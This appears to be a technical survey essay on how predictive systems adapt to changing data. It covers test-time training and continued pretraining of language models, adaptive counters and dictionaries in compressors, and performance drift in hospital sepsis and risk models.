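In 2026, Saka repeated the experiment on current open models. The procedure updated only the output projection matrix of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a part of each block that processes each position separately, and only in the last quarter of the model's blocks. It took one gradient step per 128 tokens, gave the model the preceding 2,048 tokens as context, and restored the original parameters at the start of each document. The main test used 32,000 tokens from each of a set of old books.

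| Model | Attention | Books | Reduction, nats per token | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | ordinary | 98 | 0.216 | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | ordinary | 20 | 0.227 | 8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | ordinary | 20 | 0.145 | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | hybrid | 20 | 0.012 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | hybrid | 10 | 0.019 | 0.8% |

In three of every four blocks, the hybrid models use gated linear attention, with a matrix S as the running summary. For every token, such a block computes a label k and some content v to store under it. Leaving out the gates that discount old content, the update is

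S ← S + β (v − S k) kᵀ,

where S k is what the summary currently returns for that label, and β sets the size of the correction. This is exactly one gradient step on the squared error between v and S k. A hybrid model thus already takes a small learning step at every token, inside its frozen parameters. Saka concludes that the extra gradient steps have little left to add.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not prove it. Saka treats attention as the only essential difference between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, but the models belong to separate releases and their training data may also differ. Training two models on the same text with different attention would be a cleaner test.

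On 20 of the books, Qwen3-1.7B had a loss of 3.093 nats per token with 2,048 tokens of context and 3.091 with up to 32,000. Adding gradient steps to the shorter context reduced the loss to 2.922. Saka interprets this to mean that attention copies particular items from the text, while the gradient shifts all predictions towards the document's vocabulary and style.

Part of that shift may not be specific to the document. The reduction already averaged 0.13 nats over the first tenth of each book, during which the model took at most 25 gradient steps, and reached 0.24 nats in the last tenth. The early reduction could come from the model adapting to old books in general. Similarly, the models that gained the most in the 2024 study had not trained on books. Starting each book with parameters updated on a different book would separate this general adaptation from adaptation to the particular book.

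Saka also tried larger update steps after surprising chunks. In theory this should help after a change point, and small gated networks learn to do something similar on artificial data. But on these documents it did worse than a constant learning rate. In court opinions, for example, the most surprising tokens were docket numbers, which don't help predict the rest of the text.

### Better prediction without better recall

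A lower loss is enough for compression, but people who use language models also want them to retain information from the text they have processed. Saka tested this by asking questions under three conditions. In the first, the frozen model was given the whole document. In the second, it was given only the last 2,048 tokens. In the third, Saka first updated the model's parameters on the whole document, then gave it only the last 2,048 tokens when asking the questions.

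On RULER, a set of tests that hide facts in long texts, Qwen3-4B scored 84% with a whole 4,000-token document and 32% with the short context. After updating on the whole document, it scored 31%. At 16,000 tokens, the three scores were 81%, 18% and 18%. Results were similar on contracts, court cases and other long documents. Updating made Qwen3-4B much better at predicting the documents, but it still could not answer more questions about them. Qwen3.8-27B did not recover the lost accuracy either, but this is weaker evidence because gradient steps hardly changed its loss.

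Xu, Chen and Yin (2026), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, give a formula that helps to explain this. Suppose a model takes one small step on a prompt x, with learning rate η. The log probability of the answer y then changes by about

η ⟨g_x, g_y⟩,

the product of the learning rate and the overlap between two gradients, one for the prompt and one for the answer. The next page of a book shares words and style with the last one, so steps that help with one tend to help with the other. A question about a single fact may have a gradient that hardly overlaps with that of the surrounding text.

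The overlap can also be negative, and then the step makes the answer less likely. Xu and colleagues found that a fixed learning rate was unreliable for short prompts, where the model has only a few steps to adapt. Small rates changed almost nothing, and large ones could damage the model. The researchers trained a second, small network to choose the rate for each layer and step. It typically made the first step large and the later ones much smaller.

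Saka tried to store facts in Qwen3.8-27B by training it on each one 20 times. After 100 facts, the model correctly answered 30% of questions about them in its chat format, compared with 80% when the fact was in the prompt. It answered 78% correctly when the questions used the same plain question-and-answer layout as the training text, even with the wording changed, so the facts were in its parameters but it could mostly recall them only in that layout.

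The method also lowered Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, from 86.5% to 48.5% after 30 facts. Much of the drop was due to formatting, since 94 of 200 answers lacked the required marker before the final number. Under more lenient scoring that accepted answers without the marker, the score still fell from 86% to 72%.

A different training objective avoided most of this harm. The model first classified new examples with a rule in its prompt, then learned to give the same labels without the prompt. On a scale where chance is about 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1, Qwen3-8B scored 0.83 after this training, compared with 0.84 when the rule was in its prompt. A similar update left its arithmetic performance almost unchanged.

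Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, argue that papers on updating models at test time often invite stronger conclusions than a lower loss supports. They gave three Qwen3 models made-up access codes, took one gradient step on each, and removed the text. The loss on the correct answers fell by 0.50 to 0.67 nats for direct questions, but the models produced none of the 48 codes, whether the question was direct, reworded or delayed.

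The two measurements are compatible because the number of bits saved on an answer is a poor guide to whether the model will produce it. A reduction of 0.67 nats means that a probability roughly doubles. Going from 1% to 2% saves as many bits as going from 40% to 80%, but only the second change makes the token the model's most likely choice.

With a stronger update, Qwen3-1.7B recalled 73% of the codes, but its success on a test of unrelated behaviour fell from 98% to 10%. Song and colleagues accept loss as the right measure for predicting the rest of a stream. For claims about lasting memory, they ask for tests of later recall, rewording, conflicting information and side effects, with an ordinary retrieval system as a comparison.

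### Models trained to be updated

Dynamic evaluation starts from parameters that someone trained to work well unchanged. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, instead look for starting parameters that work well after updates. Let ℓ_t(W) be the loss on token t with parameters W. Ordinary training minimises the average of

ℓ_t(W₀),

while their method, TTT-E2E, minimises the average of

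ℓ_t(W_(t−1)),

where the program obtains each W_(t−1) from W₀ by taking gradient steps on the preceding tokens. The training program has to work out how a change in W₀ would alter all those later steps, which means computing gradients of gradients.

The main model has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 164 billion tokens. Its attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens, and it updates some of its parameters after every 1,000 tokens. On books with contexts from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, it had a lower loss than a similar transformer that attends to the whole text. At 128,000 tokens, it also read the text 2.7 times faster than the transformer. Its main drawback is training time, which was 3.4 times as long as the transformer's at a context of 8,000 tokens, the length normally used for most training.

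Adaptation explains only part of the advantage. The model predicted better than the full-attention transformer during the first 1,000 tokens, before it had taken any gradient steps on the text. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting parameters can be specialized for predicting the text just ahead, because later updates will adapt the model to what follows.

Training a model to be updated did not restore exact recall. In three tests with a target string hidden in 128,000 tokens, full attention retrieved the string 99%, 86% and 64% of the time, while TTT-E2E retrieved it 6%, 5% and 3% of the time. TTT-E2E's attention window covers about 6% of the text, so it apparently retrieved the string only when the string was inside the window. This agrees with Saka's results for updates that a model was not trained for, although Saka groups TTT-E2E with methods that improve retrieval.

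Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, did improve retrieval. They update the same kind of matrix as Saka does, but in a way that links a token to the one after it. Let z_t be the internal signal that token t produces at the matrix W, and let v_t be a target for what follows, in the simplest case the embedding of the next token, the list of numbers that represents it in the model. After each chunk, the program adds to W the sum of

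η v_t z_tᵀ

over the tokens in the chunk. If a similar signal z appears later, multiplying it by the updated W adds a multiple of v_t to the output, which raises the probability of the token that followed the first time. Using the current token as the target, as earlier methods did, would mainly strengthen the token already present.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for a further 35 billion tokens with this mechanism, and gave a copy without it the same training. On RULER, the mechanism raised the score from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000, but lowered it by half a point at 4,000. Both versions kept full attention, so these gains add to what the model can already recall from context through attention.

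A separate experiment gives better evidence that the updates store information in the parameters. Feng and colleagues trained models with 4 billion parameters from scratch, with attention limited to a sliding window. At 8,000 tokens, the updates raised the score from 9.9% to 26.8%. A model with full attention and no updates scored 38.1%, so the updates made up more than half the difference. At 16,000 tokens, twice the training length, they raised the score only from 5.1% to 7.6%.

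### Training on eleven years of web crawls

Gradient steps on a single document adapt the model to that document. When a change affects all users, such as a news event or a new version of a programming library, a developer can update one model and give it to everyone. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of this approach, built from 114 monthly web crawls between May 2013 and July 2024.

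The models, most of them with 3 billion parameters, first trained on 110 billion tokens from the first crawl. They then trained on the other 113 crawls in order, with the rest of the token budget divided equally among them. In runs with a total budget of 220 billion tokens, that was slightly less than 1 billion per crawl. Other runs used 440 billion tokens in total.

The alternative was to retrain from scratch roughly every two years, on an equal amount of text from each crawl available by then. The seven models in this series used 1,160 billion tokens in total. The last one, trained on 220 billion tokens of text up to July 2024, also served as the reference. The table gives the average loss relative to that reference, in nats per token, for models with 3 billion parameters.

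| Method | Total tokens | Older crawls | Latest crawl | Later crawls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only new text at each step | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Half new text, half replay | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| The same, with the peak learning rate falling over time | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal shares of every crawl so far | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
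| Retraining every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Replay means mixing older text into each update. Without it, the model predicted the latest crawl best but lost much of its ability to predict earlier ones, which is called forgetting. When half of each update came from older crawls, most of the forgetting disappeared, and loss on the latest crawl rose by 0.018 nats. Giving every crawl an equal share of the update left too little new text, because by the end each new crawl made up less than 1% of its update.

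The gap between the last two columns of numbers also shows how much regular updating helps. With half replay, the model's loss was about 0.14 nats higher on future crawls, which were on average nearly four years ahead, than on the latest crawl it had reached.

Continued training with half replay and a falling learning rate roughly matched or beat periodic retraining on general web text, with 2.6 times less computation. It saved computation by reusing the same model for eleven years. When both methods had a budget of 220 billion tokens, continued training had higher losses than retraining on all three measures, so a developer who needed only one model, in July 2024, would have done better to train once on the whole archive.

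Changes to the training objective helped less than replay. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, slows changes to the parameters that matter most for older text. It lowered the loss on older crawls from 0.082 to 0.055 but raised the loss on the latest crawl.

### How much old text to keep

The best mixture depended on the subject. Li and colleagues tested the TiC-LM models on answers from the Stack Exchange question sites and on the documentation of two programming libraries. The figures are again relative to the reference model, on a logarithmic scale, and are for text from about the same date as the latest training data.

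| Test text | Only new text | Half replay | Equal shares | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming answers (Stack Overflow) | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |

PyTorch dates from 2016, so replay fills part of each update with pages from before the library existed. NumPy is much older, and early crawls help most with its documentation. Without replay, the models improved on NumPy until about 2016 and then gradually forgot it. Mathematics also changes slowly, and crawls from before 2016 were the most useful for answering questions about it.

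One replay rate thus implies one memory length for every subject. Li and colleagues suggest adaptive replay rates as future work.

Models can also forget old web pages without forgetting facts. Models trained only on new text remained competitive on proper nouns in Wikipedia, even in older versions of the articles. Performance on a given month's articles often peaked years after the model saw that month's crawl, evidently because later crawls repeat much of the same information.

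### One update after the cutoff

Many developers would start from an existing model and update it once. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters this way. They trained each model on educational web pages crawled after its training cutoff, using either 6 billion tokens of strictly selected text or 40 billion tokens selected less strictly. They then tested the models on questions drawn from daily news before and after the cutoff.

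Five of the six models improved on news from after the cutoff, and five improved on older news. The average gains were 0.043 on newer news and 0.027 on older news, on a score from 0 to 1 that gives each type of answer equal weight. OLMo2-7B gained the most, with 0.09 on newer news. Each model's average across 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of its original value. The larger collection added little for two of the three models tested with it.

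Many individual answers changed in ways these averages don't show. On true-or-false questions about newer events, OLMo2-7B changed 25.3% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.1% from right to wrong. Over 191 comparisons with different models and settings, each additional percentage point of answers that became right came with about 0.6 points that became wrong. Some of this is probably noise, because two rounds of random guessing would change 25% of true-or-false answers from wrong to right and another 25% from right to wrong.

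It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from learning new facts. Öncel and colleagues tested the models on questions based on articles published after the last crawl in the training data, so the data could not include those articles. Five of six models still improved, by 0.028 on average. The training may have made the models more familiar with recent people and topics, or better at this type of question, without teaching them about the events themselves.

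The small amount of forgetting seems to contradict TiC-LM, where training only on new text did considerable harm. Öncel and colleagues point out that only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in their crawls were new, so the new data included unplanned replay. But TiC-LM removed duplicates only within each month, which would leave revisited pages in its data as well. The difference more likely comes from the number of updates, 113 in TiC-LM instead of one, and from the measurement. A loss averaged over all tokens can reflect changes in wording and page layout that do not affect answers about the news.

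Gemma-3-1B answered news questions best at a learning rate of 0.00003. At ten times that rate, its factual answers became much worse, although its average score on the general tests was still rising. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only small added matrices, worked as well as training every parameter when the matrices were large enough. It used less memory but was no faster.

### What each route recovers

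The table indicates the kind of benefit each method brings, but it can't be used to rank them because the results use different texts and units.

| Route | What it recovers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Longer context | Exact details, and new names after their first appearance | With ordinary attention, work per token grows with the length of the text |
| Gradient steps on the document | Its vocabulary and style, but no measured recall in Saka's tests | 1.3 to 1.5 times the computation of a frozen model in those tests |
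| Training a model for such steps | A lower loss on long texts, and some recall with the in-place method | Much slower training for TTT-E2E, or 35 billion extra tokens for the in-place method |
| Continued training | Recent language and some recent knowledge, for every user | Regular training runs, and forgetting unless they include old text |
| Full retraining | A good balance between old and new text | In TiC-LM, 110 to 220 billion tokens for each new model |

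Gradient steps also take more memory when a system reads many documents at once, because each document needs its own copy of the changed parameters. Saka's method changes 453 million parameters in Qwen3-8B, which take up about 1.8 billion bytes per document at the precision used for the updates. A single model that is trained further and then shared by all users avoids these copies, but it can't adapt to one author's style.

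Updating a model on the test text and training it on newer data should therefore complement each other. Rannen-Triki and colleagues found that updates on the test books still reduced the loss after the model had trained on 10,000 similar books, and Lazaridou and colleagues found that updates recovered only a fifth of the improvement that newer training data provides. A direct test would be to apply dynamic evaluation to the monthly models from TiC-LM on the same new text, since these models share a design but differ in the age of their training data.

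## Compressors and predictors in service

Gradient steps on a large network are too slow for most everyday compression. According to *OpenZL* (Collet, Terrell and colleagues, 2025), Meta's compressor Zstandard (zstd) typically handles about 100 million bytes a second, while neural compressors handle about a thousand bytes a second. Systems in service therefore adapt in ways that need less computation. Video codecs use simple counters, and Meta's data centres retrain their compressors from samples. Hospitals also use predictors, but there the output leads to an action instead of a file, and a change in the source has different consequences.

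### Counters in video codecs

A video codec predicts each block of a picture from neighbouring blocks or earlier frames, then rounds the prediction errors, which loses some detail. It turns the data it has to store into binary decisions, such as whether a rounded error is zero, and encodes them losslessly with an arithmetic coder. Each kind of decision has its own context with its own running probability.

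H.264, the standard from 2003, and its successor HEVC, from 2013, update that probability after every bit x by

p ← p + σ(x − p),

where σ is a fixed fraction. This is probability smoothing, as in PAQ, with σ in place of 1 − α.

VVC, the 2020 standard, keeps two such probabilities for each context, a fast one with a large σ and a slow one with a small σ, and codes with their average. Suppose both are at 0.20, with fractions of 1/16 and 1/128, and a one arrives. The fast probability moves to 0.25 and the slow one to 0.206, so the next prediction is 0.228. After ten ones in a row, the fast probability is at 0.58, the slow one at 0.26 and the average at 0.42.

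When a steady 20% of the bits are ones, the fast counter's estimate is typically off by 7 percentage points, the slow counter's by 2.5 and their average by 4.5. After 100 ones in a row, the fast counter's estimate has reached 0.999, but the slow counter's lags, so the average is only 0.82. The average is therefore a compromise between noise and delay. It always gives the two counters equal weight, whereas fixed share and PAQ's mixer shift weight to whichever predictor has done better.

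VVC's developers used training to choose a pair of fractions for each context, along with the starting probabilities. All the fractions are powers of 1/2, so a chip can update the counters by shifting and adding, without multiplying.

If the bits in a context were independent and their probability never changed, the best σ would be close to zero. In practice, larger values compress better. Successive bits in the same context of a VVC file tend to be alike, with correlations mostly between −0.05 and 0.45. This may be because the probabilities vary from one part of the video to another, or because each bit depends on the one before it under fixed rules. A fast counter helps in both cases, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right.

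Haase, Matlage and colleagues (2020), in *State-Based Multi-Parameter Probability Estimation for Context-Based Adaptive Binary Arithmetic Coding*, measured the saving with an early version of the VVC test software. At equal picture quality, a pair of counters almost identical to VVC's used 1.01% fewer bits than HEVC's single estimator when the codec compressed every frame on its own, and 0.94% fewer when frames could also refer to other frames. The saving stayed between 0.78% and 1.15% in every class of test video, from small pictures to 3840 × 2160 pixels.

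This 1% comes from replacing an older adaptive counter with a better one, not from adaptation itself. The test doesn't isolate the benefit of a second rate, because the new counters also store their probabilities more precisely. They use 24 bits per context, compared with 7 in HEVC. A smaller version by Haase and colleagues, with 20 bits per context, kept most of the saving, at 0.96% and 0.86%. In a separate software test, VVC's arithmetic coder processed about 7% fewer symbols per second than the older one.

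### Dictionaries that go out of date

Like other Lempel–Ziv coders, Zstandard compresses a message of a few hundred bytes poorly without a dictionary, because the message has few earlier strings to point back to. To solve this problem, the compressor and decompressor both first load a dictionary of strings that are common in similar messages, so even the first bytes of a message can refer to it.

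A dictionary helps only to the extent that future data resembles the samples used to build it. If programmers rename a field that appears in every record, the old name in the dictionary becomes useless, and each message has to include the new name in full. The other entries may still help. Facebook (now Meta) described its response to this problem in a 2018 engineering post about a system named Managed Compression.

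In this system, a library inside each application compresses and decompresses data with the current dictionary. It also logs samples of the data, errors and performance figures. Scheduled scripts train a candidate dictionary on the samples, compare it with the one in use, and release it only if it does better. The library then compresses new data with the new dictionary, but it still needs the earlier dictionaries to decompress older data, so the system has to keep them available. If a new dictionary fails to load, the library can compress with an older one or with none.

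According to published figures, the first service to use dictionaries halved its storage use and cut its rate of writing to disk by three quarters. Caches could hold up to 40% more data on the same hardware. Across hundreds of uses, Managed Compression improved the compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size) by an average of 50% over the methods it replaced, making compressed files about a third smaller.

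But the baseline for these figures is the earlier compression method, not a dictionary that was never updated. Facebook doesn't report how quickly an old dictionary became less effective, how often a candidate dictionary beat the one in use, or how much of the saving depended on retraining, so the gains could come almost entirely from having a dictionary at all.

### Choosing a branch for each piece of data

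OpenZL, which Meta released in October 2025, adapts more than the dictionary. It represents a compressor as a graph of small reversible steps. For a table of star positions, for example, one step separates the columns. If a column is nearly sorted, another step can replace its values with the differences between neighbours, which are small and easy to compress. A column with few distinct values might be stored as a list of those values and a short index for each entry.

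A user describes the format of the data, and a training program searches for a good graph using samples. The graph can include control points, where the compressor picks a branch during compression based on simple statistics, such as how often strings repeat or how much neighbouring values differ. Meta says in its announcement of OpenZL that these control points handle bursts, outliers and seasonal shifts. Retraining, again through Managed Compression, handles longer-lasting changes.

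The compressed file records the steps that the compressor took. The decoder reverses those steps, so it doesn't need a copy of the trained compressor. The same decoder can therefore read files compressed before and after the compressor is retrained. With Zstandard dictionaries, the decoder also has to find the dictionary used to compress the file.

Recording the steps in OpenZL takes some space, as does identifying a returning regime in a switching source. Fixed share and partition tree weighting average instead of choosing explicitly, but their decoders have to repeat all the predictions. OpenZL moves this work to the compressor, so its design suits data that many machines will read.

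Collet and colleagues found a good candidate for such branching in US census files, where one band of records compresses much better than another. They trained a separate part of the graph for each band. They also suggest that a compressor could identify the band by quickly compressing a 32-kilobyte sample, but they did not build this automatic selection.

Their survey of OpenZL at Meta gives the following results.

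| Use | Published gain | Trained on samples? |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe (data warehouse) | Compression ratio about 15% higher than Zstandard's | Yes |
| Log aggregator | 18% smaller than with Zstandard | Yes |
| Feature storage | 10% less storage and 5% less processor use than with Zstandard | Yes |
| Nimble (column database) | 10% smaller than with Zstandard | No |
| PyTorch model checkpoints | 17% less storage on average | No |
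| Embedding storage | 30% smaller | No |

Half of these uses involve no training on samples, and their gains are about as large as the others'. Knowing that a column contains numbers, or which bits of a number form its exponent, can evidently save a lot of space even when the compressor doesn't adapt to recent data.

Collet and colleagues discuss change over time for only one entry, Scribe. They write that its data change constantly and that regular training runs have maintained the 15% gain. Neither they nor Meta's announcement gives figures for a compressor that is not retrained for a month or a year, so the loss that retraining prevents is unknown. Meta may well have the numbers, because Managed Compression compares each candidate with the configuration in use.

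### The sepsis alert in Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their records. It produces a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. The University of Michigan's hospital sent staff an alert when the score reached 6.

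In April 2020, the hospital turned these alerts off. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the decision to spurious alerts after the COVID-19 pandemic changed the hospital's mix of patients. They write that the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before the pandemic, a fever in a hospital patient was a useful sign of a bacterial infection, but in spring 2020 it was often a sign of the new virus.

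A second paper, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), confirms the date. It reports that the hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had complained that there were too many. The two accounts are not independent, since Karandeep Singh, who chaired the hospital committee responsible for the decision, is an author of both.

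Wong and colleagues compared the weeks three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case in each of four hospital systems.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and those patients were healthier than average. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* gives two possible explanations for the other 410 alerts a day. The new patients may have been sicker, or the model may have become less accurate because the mix of illnesses had changed.

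We can't tell from the number of alerts which of these explanations is right. For example, suppose 100 patients trigger an alert, 30 of whom have sepsis, and later 300 patients trigger one. If 90 of the 300 have sepsis, the alerts are as reliable as before and the hospital has three times as many cases to treat. If only 30 have sepsis, the share of alerts that are correct has fallen from 30% to 10%.

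Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy in 2021, and the letter by Finlayson and colleagues gives no accuracy figures. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the alerts had become a burden but doesn't show how many were wrong. Wong and colleagues add that even correct alerts might have been of little use, because hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis.

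"Paused" describes what happened to Michigan's alerts better than "decommission", the word Finlayson and colleagues use, which suggests a permanent end. A later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), states that all its hospitals, including Michigan's, used the original model for alerts until they introduced its successor. Michigan's data on the successor begin in November 2024, so the alerts must have resumed before then.

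### Later evidence on drift in hospitals

The 2026 study also shows how much the right settings depend on the patients. It covers 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had adjusted the new model to its own past data. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. The new model ranked patients by risk better than the original did at all four systems, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

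A model can also depend on the behaviour of the doctors it is meant to warn. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that a sepsis model was no more accurate than a coin toss when it received only data from before patients had any treatment or medical tests. The model had apparently relied on orders for antibiotics or blood tests, which are signs that a doctor already suspects an infection. Its predictions could therefore change when doctors order tests earlier or later, even if the patients stay the same.

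The largest recent study of drift concerns a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate a patient's risk of entering hospital or dying within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) followed the model's scores for 7.2 million veterans and compared December 2016 with December 2020. Among the highest-scoring tenth of patients, whom the study counted as high-risk, the share who entered hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms. Performance did not drift significantly between 2016 and 2018, so the change mostly coincided with the pandemic.

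Two of the usual summary measures did not show this. Overall accuracy stayed stable because most patients were correctly classed as low-risk in both years. The area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients, was also stable.

Nearly all the extra false alarms follow from the outcome becoming rarer, so they need not mean that the model had become worse at ranking patients. The high-risk group is always a tenth of all patients, but the share of all patients who entered hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. In 2016, the high-risk group contained 48% of the patients who entered hospital or died. If it had still contained 48% in 2020, 14.4% of the group would have entered hospital or died, almost exactly the observed figure. The fall may not mean that veterans were healthier, since people also stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic.

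This would also explain why the drift did not shrink when Kolla and colleagues retrained the model on the 2016 data without the inputs they suspected. They had identified 19 inputs whose distributions had shifted, including clinic visits, telephone consultations and blood test results. In their summary, they call these variables significant contributors to drift, but the retraining doesn't support the claim that the variables caused it.

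In December 2020, the model's average prediction was 3.7%, while the actual rate was 3.0%. This mismatch is tiny when measured in bits. A compressor that encoded the outcomes of all 5.5 million patients using a constant probability of 3.7% instead of 3.0% would need about 800 extra bytes. The error matters far more when staff have to follow up each false alarm.

Hospitals have little guidance on how to look for such changes. Okunola, in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, notes that American and European regulators encourage monitoring but don't specify methods. Checks on a model's inputs or scores are quick but can miss changes that matter to patients, and checks on outcomes need data that a hospital may not have. An interview study, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), lists new laboratory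 equipment and new treatment guidelines among the changes that can make predictions fail. There are still few reports of monitoring systems in operation, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*.

### Visible and hidden costs

A lossless compressor with a bad model still reproduces the data exactly, as long as the decoder has the same model. The compressed file is larger, though, which an engineer can see as soon as compression finishes. Data that is harder to compress also produces a larger file, so finding the cause takes a direct comparison, as it does with language models on newer text. RocksDB's *Dictionary compression* (2021) describes a feature of the database engine that compresses a sample of live data blocks both with and without a dictionary. It stores one version and discards the other after recording its size.

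The same method could measure drift. If an engineer compressed the same sample with last year's dictionary and the current one, the difference in compressed size would be the space that retraining saved on that sample. The comparison is fair because the choice of compressor doesn't affect what users write next.

A hospital can't compare sizes this way. A wrong risk score looks the same as a right one until the outcome is known, which takes 90 days for the veterans' model. In Michigan, the first sign of trouble was the nurses' workload. If the pandemic had instead made the model miss more cases, there would have been fewer alerts and nobody would have had a reason to complain.

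Even complete outcome data can mislead, because staff act on the predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes how a prediction can change a patient's treatment and therefore the outcome being predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra care, and the alert leads to treatment that prevents deterioration in 20 of those 40. The records then show 20 correct alerts out of 100. They would show the same for a useless alert that flagged 100 patients, 20 of whom would deteriorate regardless of treatment. If a developer retrains the first model on these outcomes, it will underestimate such patients' risk without extra care.

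The bias can also make a model look better than it is. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders and so help create the case it appears to have predicted. Wong and colleagues checked for this by comparing the rate of sepsis before and after the new model's introduction and found no significant difference. This makes a large effect less likely, but a real change in the number of infections could have hidden one.

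A model run silently, with its scores recorded but not shown to staff, cannot affect treatment. The hospitals in that study ran the old sepsis model silently while the new one sent alerts. Both models scored the same patients, but the outcomes still reflected the care that followed the new model's alerts. To measure the alerts' effect, a hospital would have to send them for some randomly chosen patients or wards and withhold them for others.
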